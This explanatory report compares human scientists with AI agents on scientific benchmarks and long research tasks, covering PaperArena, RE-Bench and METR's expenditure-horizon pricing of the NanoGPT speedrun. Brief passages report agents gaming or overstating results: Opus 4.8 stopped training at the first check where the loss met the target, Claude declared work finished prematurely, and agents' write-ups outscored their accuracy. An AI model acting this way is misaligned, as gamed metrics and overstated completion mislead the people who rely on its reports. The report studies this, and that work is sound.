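# Human scientists and AI agents on hard scientific reasoning: what the comparisons show

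## How scientists and AI agents are compared

Researchers compare human scientists with AI systems by giving both the same scientific tasks, or by asking scientists to judge what the systems produce. The tasks range from multiple-choice chemistry questions that take minutes to research projects that take months. Forecasters use the results to estimate how much AI could speed up research. The results can seem to contradict one another when tests set different tasks and take their human baselines from different sources. For example, the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the best AI models outscore the average chemist on chemistry questions, but that leading models score below 20% on a test of replicating whole astrophysics papers.

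### Terms

A *model* is a trained program that takes in text, and often images, and returns text. A chemist might type in a reaction and ask what it yields. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as code, search and files. In ChemAgents, for example, the language model Llama-3.1-70B controls a robotic platform that synthesises compounds and then tries to improve the synthesis. The software around the model is its *scaffold*, also called a harness. It supplies the tools, the memory and the working loop, so a model analysing a genome can run a script, read the error message and try again. An agent's score depends on both the model and the scaffold, so evaluators who want to compare models alone run them all in the same scaffold, as Stanford HAI does when it charts results on a programming test.

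A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, such as 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry with an answer key. The *budget* is the limit on the time, computing or money a person or agent can use to finish a task. In trials that the trade magazine R&D World described, agents had six days and $3,000 to produce a research paper.

Many scientific answers are too long to check against a key, so experts write a *rubric*, a list of criteria for marking them. One rubric in *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is for a question about a family of dyes. An answer earns a full point for explaining what certain shifts in a spectrum indicate about the currents in the molecule's ring, half a point for identifying the pattern without explaining it, and nothing for misreading it. The marker is often a *model judge*, an AI model that marks the work of people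 or other models. For these questions, GPT-5 marks each answer against the rubric and returns the number of points. *Contamination* is the presence of a test's answers in a model's training data or in sources it can search. A physics test that reuses textbook exercises runs this risk because a model may have already seen the worked solutions.

Tasks also differ in how the work is judged. A program can score the result of a *verifiable task*, for instance by comparing an agent's predictions of protein stability with laboratory values it never saw. An *open-ended task* has no fixed metric or answer, and choosing the question, method or evidence is part of the work, as when a biologist must decide which experiment would explain a puzzling result. Verifiable tasks are easier to mark and depend less on the marker's taste, but the marking can still go wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*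 (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that asks for the tension in a rope tying together three balls of weight *P*, with a fourth ball resting on top. A model answered *P*/(3√6). The scoring program gave it zero, although the answer key's √6*P*/18 is the same quantity after multiplying top and bottom by √6.

### Three kinds of human reference

A score of 60% means little until someone says what a scientist would have scored. Evaluators get that figure in one of three ways.

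In a *matched human attempt*, people do the same task under the same limits as the agent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that a model took the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limits of ten hours for six problems, with 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile, so under those limits it did about as well as the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the gold medal threshold. Even with 50 submissions, the comparison was not quite equal, because the system generated many candidate programs and chose which to submit, a step worth nearly 60 points. People and agents can therefore do very different amounts of work under the same rules. Matched attempts also take hours or days of specialists' time, so they tend to be few and short.

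A *published human result* comes from existing papers or methods, and the people who produced it had no set time limit. In the astrophysics replication test, for example, scientists did the work before anyone thought of testing an agent on it. Comparing an agent with a published result can show whether it matches or surpasses existing science on problems far too large for a volunteer to attempt in an afternoon. The comparison doesn't show what a scientist would have achieved within the agent's budget. The original researchers may have needed three years, or they may have stopped once the result was good enough to publish, which would make it easier to beat than it sounds. Contamination is also a concern because the result is already public.

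Under an *expert standard*, an expert judges whether the agent's work is good enough, and no person repeats the task. Experts judged the papers from the six-day trials this way and gave them reject and strong-reject scores. An expert standard is often the only practical reference for long, open-ended work, but it does not show how many scientists would have passed. Human researchers' papers get rejected too, so an acceptance or rejection alone does not show whether an agent is better or worse than the typical researcher.

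Good reporting makes clear which of these references a claim is based on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why and offer another point of reference. But in the neighbouring field of models that interpret images, *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 benchmark reports and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

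### Why exam questions stopped separating experts from models

Early comparisons mostly used exam questions, which worked for a while. The best-known set is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions so that people could not find the answers with a search engine. The hardest 198 form a subset called GPQA Diamond.

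In a sample question from *GPQA*, as included in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests, two quantum states last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose which of four energy differences would let an experimenter tell them apart. The energy of a short-lived state is uncertain by roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by its lifetime. For the shorter-lived state, that is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, and only one option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts, is larger. The question requires knowledge of physics and one short chain of reasoning, but no data or instruments.

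According to Steel.dev's *General reasoning benchmark*, skilled people from outside the field answered 34% of GPQA's questions correctly after more than half an hour with free use of the web. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Experts with PhDs in the field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting identified mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4, the leading model at the time, scored 39%, which was close to the outsiders' score and well below the experts'.

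The date when models passed human experts on GPQA Diamond depends on which experts they are compared with. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had scored 77.3%, beating the PhD holders it had recruited to answer the same questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a *Nature* story reprinted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. But o1 scored below GPQA's expert validators, who reach 81.2% on the Diamond questions. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to pass that mark, scoring 87.7% in late 2024, by Stanford HAI's account. o1's lead was also uneven across subjects, with scores of 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD holder in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD holder would be expected to solve.

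After that, scores approached the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm, lists GPT-6 Astra first with 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers out of 198. (The same page gives the experts' score on Diamond as 65%, the figure that Steel.dev reports for GPQA as a whole.) On Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, the top two models were a quarter of a percentage point apart on 1 September 2026, the equivalent of half a question. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. The leading models' scores are now too high for the test to rank them against one another, let alone measure how far they are from specialists.

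In chemistry, too, the best models score above the average of the human experts who took ChemBench, a benchmark of more than 2,700 question-and-answer pairs, but they struggle with some basic tasks. A model's high overall score therefore doesn't show that it can handle the basics, which a chemist who can answer the advanced questions normally can. Beating the average chemist is also easier than beating a specialist in the topic of each question.

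Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built FrontierScience because models were already scoring near the maximum on older tests. For the Olympiad set, 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote problems that can be answered with a number, a formula or a phrase, such as finding where a small mass can rest in a frame that rotates with two larger ones. For the Research set, 45 scientists wrote sub-problems like those that come up during a research project, each needing at least three to five hours. In one, solvers must work out how waves behave in a plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along and across the magnetic field, and they earn points for intermediate equations as well as for the final condition. A solver succeeds on a Research problem by scoring at least seven points out of ten. The Research problems fix the question but leave the method open,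 so they fall somewhere between verifiable and open-ended tasks. The team published 100 Olympiad and 60 Research problems and held back the rest to check for contamination.

The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. The older GPT-4o scored 12% and under 1%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*. By May 2026, the top Olympiad score on Wizwand's public leaderboard, *Scientific olympiad problem solving on FrontierScience Olympiad*, was 80%, from a system that runs several agents in parallel. The top Research score, on Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, was 33.4%, from Seed-2.0-Pro. Both lists predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best scores at the end of 2026 are probably higher.

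The gap between the 80% and 33% scores may partly reflect the difference between passing exams and doing research. But no scientist took either set of problems under test conditions, so nobody knows whether a typical postdoctoral researcher would reach seven points on a third of the Research problems or on nearly all of them. The question writers also discarded or reworked problems that OpenAI's own models could already solve, which lowers those models' scores. The Research set can still be used to compare models with one another and with the passing mark its writers chose.

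The best AI systems score close to top human contestants on real olympiad exams, where human results are available for comparison. Stanford HAI reports that an agent called Physics Supernova scored 23.5 out of 30 at the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, which ranks 14th among 406 participants. *ScienceArena* (2026) found that the best models exceed the human winner's score on the 2023 International Biology Olympiad, though their training data may well include an exam that old.

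Some of the remaining difficulty in exam-style physics came from the tests themselves. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review six benchmarks in their own subfields and sort the models' apparent failures into genuine errors, marking errors and faulty questions. In the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, only four of the 152 audited failures were genuine errors. The audit raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 32.3% to 87.5% on CritPt, a set of research-level problems that experts wrote for the benchmark, and from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, which experts also wrote.

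The second of those gains should be discounted somewhat, because the auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. They could therefore remove undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, and dropping faulty questions cut the set from 202 to 116. The CritPt result is more reliable, because the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 problems examined when the auditors kept the original wording and used reference answers they had derived themselves.

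Some question sets are still hard for AI models. On *FrontierMat* (2026), which covers materials research, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7% in October 2026. Given the record in physics, though, a low score on a new exam is weak evidence of a lasting human lead until experts have checked the questions and people have taken the exam.

### Why evaluators turned to agents and longer tasks

The larger problem with exams is that they omit much of what scientists do. FrontierScience's guidelines require an Olympiad question to supply every variable, unit and piece of information needed to answer it. Working scientists rarely have all of this. They have to decide whether a question is worth asking and then find the evidence, some of which will be missing or wrong. They also have no answer key, so any errors they miss go into the paper. A correct answer to a set question does not show that a system can do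 any of this. Wang and colleagues list proposing new research directions among the things their benchmark largely misses.

Developers of agents describe the same shortfall. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a technical report on one agent system, observes that knowing the correct answer is often not enough to complete a task, because the agent must also keep a plan coherent over many steps, debug its code, and recover from a failed action without losing its progress. Agents seem particularly weak at noticing errors. *K-Bench* (2026) scored nine models on real requests that scientists had put to agents. All nine scored higher for communicating their work than for its scientific accuracy, with averages of 7.33 and 6.22, so a reader who judged the science by the write-up alone would overrate it.

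Evaluators have turned to longer tasks. On 4 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index as saturated and added, among other things, simulated office projects that span several weeks and thousands of source files. The firm also runs Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out 70 research workflows written by domain experts, each with its own automatic checks. In early comparisons on longer tasks, people again outperform agents. In the most quoted of these, PaperArena, the best agent scored 38.8% and PhD experts scored 83.5%. Stanford HAI's headline that agents score roughly half as high as PhD experts is based on this result.

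## PaperArena: the claim that agents score half as well as PhD experts

In April 2026 *Nature* reported in a headline that human scientists "trounce" the best AI agents. The story covered Stanford's AI Index, but the claim changed as others repeated it. AESOP Academy (2026) described "a new study published in Nature" in which researchers tested agents and experts on problems requiring flexibility and recovery from unexpected complications. The experiment behind the claim was older and narrower than this description, and *Nature* had no part in it.

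The claim comes from the science chapter of the AI Index, where Stanford HAI presents PaperArena's scores, 38.8% for agents and 83.5% for PhD experts, as results on "end-to-end scientific research tasks". Stanford HAI repeats both scores in its web summary, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). It doesn't mention in either place that the experts were three PhD candidates with an AI assistant, or that every question was about AI research.

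"End-to-end" is also too strong. PaperArena's agents answer questions about existing papers, and the test's makers already know the answers. Nobody chooses a research question, runs a new experiment or writes a paper. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI more accurately describes PaperArena as a test of whether agents can combine evidence from several papers.

### How PaperArena works

For *PaperArena*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started with 14,435 open-access AI papers, all from 2025 to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. GPT-4o-mini gave each paper 20 yes-or-no labels covering its field, method, influence and type of evaluation, and the team measured the distance between two papers by counting the labels that differed. They first picked 50 typical papers, chosen to minimize the total distance from each paper in the collection to its nearest pick. Then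 they added 50 unusual papers one at a time, always taking the one farthest from everything already picked. This kept the most crowded topics from dominating the final 100.

Gemini 2.5 Pro then drafted questions and answers from those papers, along with the sequence of tools each question should need. It was instructed to write questions that nobody could answer by reading just the source paper. One version of the study gives the number of drafts as 1,215 and another as 2,875. Five PhD experts threw out drafts that were trivial, unsolvable or based on something the model had made up. They rewrote the rest to sound like a researcher's own queries, removing phrases that gave away where to look. That left 784 questions, of which 126 are multiple choice, 373 need a short answer such as a number, and 285 need an explanation.

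Agents get eight tools. Four read documents: one turns a PDF into text, one searches that text, one extracts tables and one interprets figures. Of the other four, one looks up a paper's citations, one searches the web, one queries a database of conference papers and one runs Python code.

One of the examples in Gemini's instructions shows how the tools fit together. A paper's second table lists a score of 65.4 for Llama-2, an older language model, and cites the original Llama-2 paper. The question asks how far that figure is from the one in the original. The agent has to:

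1. convert the first paper from PDF to text;
2. extract the 65.4 from its table;
3. look up the citation to find the original paper;
4. convert that paper to text as well;
5. find the score for the same portion of the same dataset in its results table;
6. subtract one number from the other in code.

If the original score were 67.1, the answer would be 1.7. Each step is easy for someone who reads such papers every week. But an agent that takes its number from the neighbouring column in step 5 will get the question wrong even if it subtracts correctly, and it will get no credit for the five steps it got right.

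PaperArena tested nine models in two scaffolds. In one, a single agent alternates between reasoning and using a tool. In the other, a manager agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to worker agents. Each run could take up to 40 steps, and output was capped at 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). That cap may be tight for models that reason at length before answering.

GPT-4o marked each answer right or wrong. On the 200 questions that people also answered, its marks matched those of human markers for 98.5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 98% of the PhD candidates' answers. Marking errors therefore can't explain much of the 45-percentage-point gap.

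### The scores

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, in the scaffold with a manager. The table compares its results with those of the PhD candidates.

| Questions | Best agent | PhD candidates | Agent's score as a share of theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 62.9% | 90.0% | 70% |
| Medium | 41.6% | 85.6% | 49% |
| Hard | 18.5% | 76.2% | 24% |
| All | 38.8% | 83.5% | 46% |

The gap was widest on hard questions that needed an explanation. The agent answered 19 of 140 correctly (13.6%), while the candidates answered 28 of 34 (82.4%). The candidates did at least as well on explanations as on multiple choice, but the agent scored 46% on multiple choice and 29% on explanations.

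The other agents were not far behind Gemini. In the same scaffold, OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored 37.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 36.7%, and the weakest model, Kimi-K2-Instruct, scored 26.3%. Gemini's narrow lead is weak evidence that it is the better agent, because it also drafted the questions and may have produced more of the kind it handles well. The two Qwen3 models scored lower because they cannot process images, and they got only about 12% of the questions about figures and tables right.

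Wang, Cheng and colleagues also compared how people and agents worked. The candidates used 6.5 steps per question on average and the best agent used 8.6. The team calculated *efficiency* as the share of a solver's steps that also appear in the reference sequence for that question. The candidates' efficiency was 75%, or about five steps on the reference path per question, and the agent's was 45%, or about four. The measure is a little unfair to people and agents who find a good route that the question's writers did not think of.

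Much of the agents' wasted effort came from running code and searching the web. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran code more than five times as often as the reference sequences required and searched the web more than twice as often, but it used the PDF converter almost exactly as often as needed. The team found that 38% of the model's faulty steps repeated earlier work, such as converting a paper it had already converted. Another 24% were badly formed requests to a tool, and 23% were steps in an impossible order, such as analysing a figure before opening the paper. Only the remaining 15% were failures of the tools themselves.

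Poor planning explains only part of the gap. In one experiment, a single agent given the correct sequence of tools for each question beat the agents that had a manager to plan for them, so better plans would have raised the scores. But the agent still made mistakes in using the tools, which led it to waste more steps as the questions got harder. Running an agent several times and taking the most common answer also helped, though each extra run added less.

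### The human reference

The "PhD experts" were three computer science PhD candidates. They had 16 hours over two days to answer 200 of the 784 questions. That is just under five minutes per question if each of them answered all 200, or about 14 minutes if they divided the work. They could search the web, write Python and use GPT-4o to help them understand the papers.

This comparison is close to a matched human attempt, because people and agents answered questions from the same set and the same judge marked their answers. The match is incomplete in three ways.

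The first is that the agent's 38.8% is an average over all 784 questions, while the candidates' 83.5% covers only 200. This matters very little. Reweighting the agent's results to match the mix of question types that the candidates faced gives a score of 38.7%. Chance in the choice of the 200 questions could move the human score by about five points either way, which is also small compared with the gap between the two scores.

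The candidates' use of GPT-4o matters more, because it makes the comparison one between people assisted by an AI model and agents working alone. Without GPT-4o, the candidates might have scored lower or run out of time. No group worked without it, so its contribution is unknown.

The participants were also working in or near their own field. A computer science student knows what a baseline is and where a machine-learning paper usually reports one. A chemist would probably do worse on the same questions, so 83.5% is a specialist's score. With only three participants, the exact size of the lead is uncertain, because a different three could have scored noticeably higher or lower. But only a very weak group would have scored as low as the agent, so the finding that people beat these agents on these questions is solid.

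### What "half as well" means

The best agent got about 46 questions right for every 100 that the candidates did. That ratio depends heavily on the share of hard questions in the set. It would have been 70% with only the easy questions and a quarter with only the hard ones.

An agent can score half as well as the experts while being only moderately less reliable at each step of the work. Suppose a question takes six steps, all of which must succeed, and a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. A solver who gets each step right 97% of the time will answer 83% of such questions correctly, while one who gets each step right 85% of the time will answer 38%. These are almost exactly the two scores in PaperArena. Real agents sometimes notice a mistake and go back, so this example is an illustration, not an estimate of their reliability. The same effect means that a modest improvement in reliability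 at each step could close much of the gap.

The scores don't measure how fast agents work or how much time they would save a scientist, though the human score is some evidence that a person with an AI assistant can do this work well. The results also don't show how agents would do on papers in biology or physics, where the figures, methods and conventions are different.

The result is also old. The most recent of the nine models date from July 2025, and the leaderboard on PaperArena's website still listed the same nine in November 2025. When the headline about the "best" agents appeared in April 2026, the top-scoring model was about ten months old.

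### The Index's other low scores

Stanford HAI also cites other evidence that agents struggle with research, but few of the other results in the chapter come with a human score. One exception is PHYBench, a set of 500 original physics problems, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9% and human experts scored 61.9%. On UnivEARTH, a set of 140 questions about satellite observations of the Earth, agents answered 33% correctly and their code failed 58% of the time. On AstaBench, which has more than 2,400 problems from across the research process, the best agent scored about 0.53 and cost roughly $3.40 per problem. Stanford HAI says that the best agents fall well below expert level on both AstaBench and PaperArena, but gives an expert score only for PaperArena.

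The chapter also points out that few discoveries by AI systems have held up in real experiments. One success came from a system called the Virtual Lab, which designed 92 candidate antibodies against the virus that causes COVID-19. More than 90% of them bound to their target. As Stanford HAI says, laboratory tests are slow and expensive, and scientists won't spend money on an AI system's idea without a good reason to expect a result. Some of the untested ideas may therefore be good, so the small number of confirmed discoveries is weaker evidence against agents than it looks.

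Stanford HAI says in a heading that models "cannot reproduce published research", and under it cites a score of below 20% on ReplicationBench, the astrophysics replication test. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one field. Papers also often leave out details that a replication needs, so it would help to know how much of each paper another astrophysicist could reproduce.

The most outdated figure is the 17% for BixBench. *Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in March 2025 as a test of bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Agents receive a dataset and an open-ended research scenario, and must analyse the data and interpret the results. The 17% comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, although the Index's highlight attributes it to "frontier models" in general.

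Current models have nearly reached the maximum on BixBench. Mirror Physics' *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* gives the company's own agent, Axon, a score of 92% on BixBench-Verified-50, a smaller set of well-specified questions. Part of the rise from 17% must come from removing unclear questions, so the two scores cannot be compared directly. But agents also do well on a separate test of bioinformatics investigations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) on 5 November with 81.1%, taking about 18 minutes and costing $2.95 per test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 79.6% in half the time, for 37 cents per test.

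Agents' success on short analyses led the company Edison Scientific to release a much longer test, BixBench3, in August 2026. *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) explains that most existing science benchmarks consist of analyses that would take a person about an hour, while each of its tasks is the size of a whole study. Each of the 20 tasks is built around a published paper in computational biology. The agent receives the research objective, a general plan and the paper's raw data, and has to write a working analysis that produces the study's main results, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of cells than another. A program then compares these outputs, 138 across all the tasks, with those from the published study (Koch, 2026).

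On this test, the best of 13 models, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48, and the weakest, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 0.00. According to Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43. The largest ran for 24 hours and cost $525. The company adds new models as they come out, so the top score may have risen since.

BixBench3 has no human score, so the 0.48 doesn't support another claim that agents do half as well as scientists. The published study gets full marks by definition because its outputs are the answer key. A second team of biologists working from the same data and general plan would make some different choices, for example about which poor-quality samples to discard, and would probably fail to reproduce some of the published outputs too.

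## RE-Bench and the NanoGPT speedrun: how time and money change the result

Unlike most of the long tests described so far, RE-Bench has a human score for every task. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, released it in November 2024 as the first careful set of matched human attempts in machine-learning research. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven tasks, and agents worked on the same tasks. Whether the experts or the agents scored higher depended on how much time both had.

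### How RE-Bench works

Each task is verifiable, and the aim is to score as high as possible. In one, the expert or agent receives a script that trains a language model on new examples and must make it run as fast as possible without changing what it does. They might time each part to find the slow ones, remove needless copying, or divide the work better among the GPUs (the chips that do most of the computing in AI).

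METR put all seven tasks on one scale by giving the starting code a score of 0 and METR's own strong solution a score of 1. For the script, the scale follows the logarithm of the running time, so each halving of the time adds the same amount to the score. If, hypothetically, the script started at 400 seconds and METR's solution took 100, a version that took 200 seconds would score 0.5 and one that took 50 would score 1.5. The experts found the tasks hard but manageable, with 82% of their attempts scoring above 0 and 24% scoring 1 or more.

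An agent with a 32-hour budget can make one long attempt or many short ones. METR used a *best-of-k* rule, which divides the budget among *k* separate attempts and keeps the highest score. This suits agents that sometimes find a good solution quickly but get stuck when they don't. If a half-hour attempt has a 10% chance of finding a useful trick, there is an 81% chance that at least one of 16 attempts (eight hours' worth) will find it. But the rule requires a reliable way to pick the best attempt. RE-Bench's scoring program provides one, whereas a biologist with 16 rival interpretations of a dataset has nothing similar.

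With two hours each, the best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents.

The experts had planned for eight hours, so their two-hour score is what they had reached a quarter of the way through, when some were probably still learning the code. People told to finish in two hours would probably have tried for a quick gain first. METR has since written that, for this reason, people and agents should ideally both know their budget in advance. The 32-hour human score is the best of several attempts by different people, and one expert with four working days might do better or worse.

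Newer models have come close to the maximum pass rate on the test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a table built from METR's published logs, reports pass rates across the seven tasks of 1% for o1-preview, which was in the 2024 comparison, 38% for GPT-5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Pass rates can't be converted back to the original scale, so they don't show whether Opus 4.6 would beat the experts if each had 32 hours. The experts' twofold lead was measured against 2024 agents and can't be assumed to hold for current ones.

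An hour of an expert's time also costs far more than an hour of an agent's, which makes hours an awkward unit for comparing them. METR paid its experts about $1,855 per eight-hour attempt, while the agents' model use cost about $123 over the same time. Excluding the GPUs that both needed, one human attempt cost as much as about 15 agent attempts.

### METR's expenditure horizon

In *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026), METR proposed comparing people and agents by cost instead. The method works for tasks with a continuous score, such as a program's running time:

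1. Run an agent for a long time and record its best score at each level of spending, including the cost of computing for its experiments.
2. Estimate the score that people reach for each amount of money, starting from the same code.
3. Plot both curves on the same axes.
4. Find the largest budget at which the agent still matches or beats people. This is the *expenditure horizon*.

Let *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) be the agent's score after spending *x* dollars, and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) the human score for the same money. The horizon is the largest *x* for which *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≥ *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*).

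In an invented example, people cut a program's running time by 1% for every $1,000 spent on them. The agent's percentage cut is twice the square root of its spending in thousands of dollars, so its progress is fast at first and then slows.

| Budget | People's gain | Agent's gain | What people would charge for the agent's gain | Saving from using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0.25% | 1% | $1,000 | $750 |
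| $1,000 | 1% | 2% | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| $2,250 | 2.25% | 3% | $3,000 | $750 |
| $4,000 | 4% | 4% | $4,000 | $0 |
| $9,000 | 9% | 6% | $6,000 | −$3,000 |

The human and agent curves cross at $4,000, which is the expenditure horizon. The saving from using the agent is largest at $1,000, where an extra dollar buys the same improvement from either. Above $1,000, an extra dollar buys more improvement from people, although the agent's total stays ahead until $4,000. A manager who could hire both would therefore stop paying for the agent at $1,000.

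The horizon has no finite value if agents win at every budget. If the two curves have similar slopes, a small error in either one moves the horizon a long way. The horizon also compares people working alone with agents working alone, and a person who uses an agent well might beat both.

### Pricing the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. A run ends when the model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. Entrants build on the code of the previous record. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some records needed little more than a software update. Another introduced Muon, a new *optimizer* (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers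 during training), which the developers of much larger models such as Kimi K2 later adopted.

Four of the 77 records are credited to an AI agent as well as a person. METR judged none of the four ideas to be deep, although one agent, Station, found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, because four recent human records picked at random would look much the same.

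Contributors hadn't logged their hours, so METR had to estimate the cost of human progress. Two of the most prolific contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six of their records for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion, then scaled the estimates up because they were too low for those six. This gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500. The cost per 1% had stayed surprisingly steady while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half.

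This human curve combines a published human result with working hours recalled from memory, so it is much less certain than RE-Bench's timed attempts. The hours are probably also too low. METR left out roughly 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this comes to about 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the entries.

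METR gave six AI models up to five days and $10,000 each, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. The late starting point mattered because in earlier trials, which began from a 2024 record, the models had prior knowledge of some later records. In those trials, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements". None of the models tested showed any knowledge of records after number 78.

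When METR re-ran the agents' solutions many times, the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were $0. The other four agents had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%. At METR's estimated price, $10,000 of human work would have produced a gain of about 4%.

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs" and rejected several changes as brittle. In one of these, Opus 4.8 stopped training at the first check where the loss reached the target.

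The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, as METR's own recalculation shows.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If the true price is nearer $5,000, as the uncounted hours suggest, agents stay competitive up to noticeably larger budgets than the headline figures imply. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks many were wasteful. A better scaffold could have made experiments cheaper, but this would mainly have brought the same small gains sooner, because the agents would still have run short of good ideas at about the same point.

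### Cunningham's argument: cheaply or not at all

Tom Cunningham of METR had described this pattern three months earlier in *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026). He observes that agents tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to fail at it whatever the budget. Few tasks fall in between, where an agent succeeds but costs more than a person. Spending on agents therefore brings large returns at first and then very little.

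METR compares this to picking apples. A picker without a ladder quickly clears the low branches, and a second picker of the same height finds no apples within reach. Similarly, an agent that beats people on a $1,000 budget won't achieve twice as much if it runs again from where it stopped, because it has already found most of the improvements it can.

A company can therefore get a lot of value from agents while spending little on them. Cunningham shows this with *elasticity*, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If a company keeps spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar of value, its spending divided by the total value equals the elasticity. In the invented example above, the agent's elasticity is one half, and the best plan was to spend $1,000 on work worth $2,000. With an elasticity of one tenth, the company would spend only $100 for every $1,000 of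 value.

There is reasonably good evidence that agents up to 2025 had steeper diminishing returns than people. They beat people on small budgets and lost on large ones in both RE-Bench and PaperBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of replicating machine-learning papers. On the speedrun, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 stopped improving almost immediately. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, from the same period, found that agents struggled even to re-implement records people had already set, despite detailed hints.

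The newer models GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, however, kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, by roughly the same amount with each doubling, so "not at all" is too strong for them. They were still finding improvements past the horizon, but people could have found them for less. Cunningham expected this middle ground to be nearly empty. METR's results fit well with Cunningham's weaker claim that agents' returns diminish faster than people's at every level of spending.

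### Agents against the human record

Later speedruns are a harder test of the argument, because agents ran for longer and some beat the best human entry. In May 2026 the AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents on a separate track of the contest. Entrants on this track may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, and they compete to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990.

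The agents had a lot of help. They built on the human entries, which they could read as they came in. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also stepped in about 100 times, sometimes to restart an agent, because Claude tended to declare the work finished and wait for instructions.

The record was also expensive. The two agents used about 14,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost $42,000 at an assumed price of $3 an hour, excluding the models' own fees. Their result was 2% better than the human one. By METR's estimate, a 2% improvement would take about $5,000 of human labour, although that estimate comes from the other track and may not apply here. The agents beat the human record, but hiring people might have been a better use of the money.

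Agents have also improved the record on the main track. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, published in June 2026, reports results from the company's automated research system on several such contests. The system cut the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, according to BestHub's *Recursive AI Takes Its First Step*. That is a gain of 2.8%, nearly twice Opus 4.8's gain in METR's runs. At METR's price, it is worth about $7,000 of human labour, so the system was cheaper than people only if its search cost less than that.

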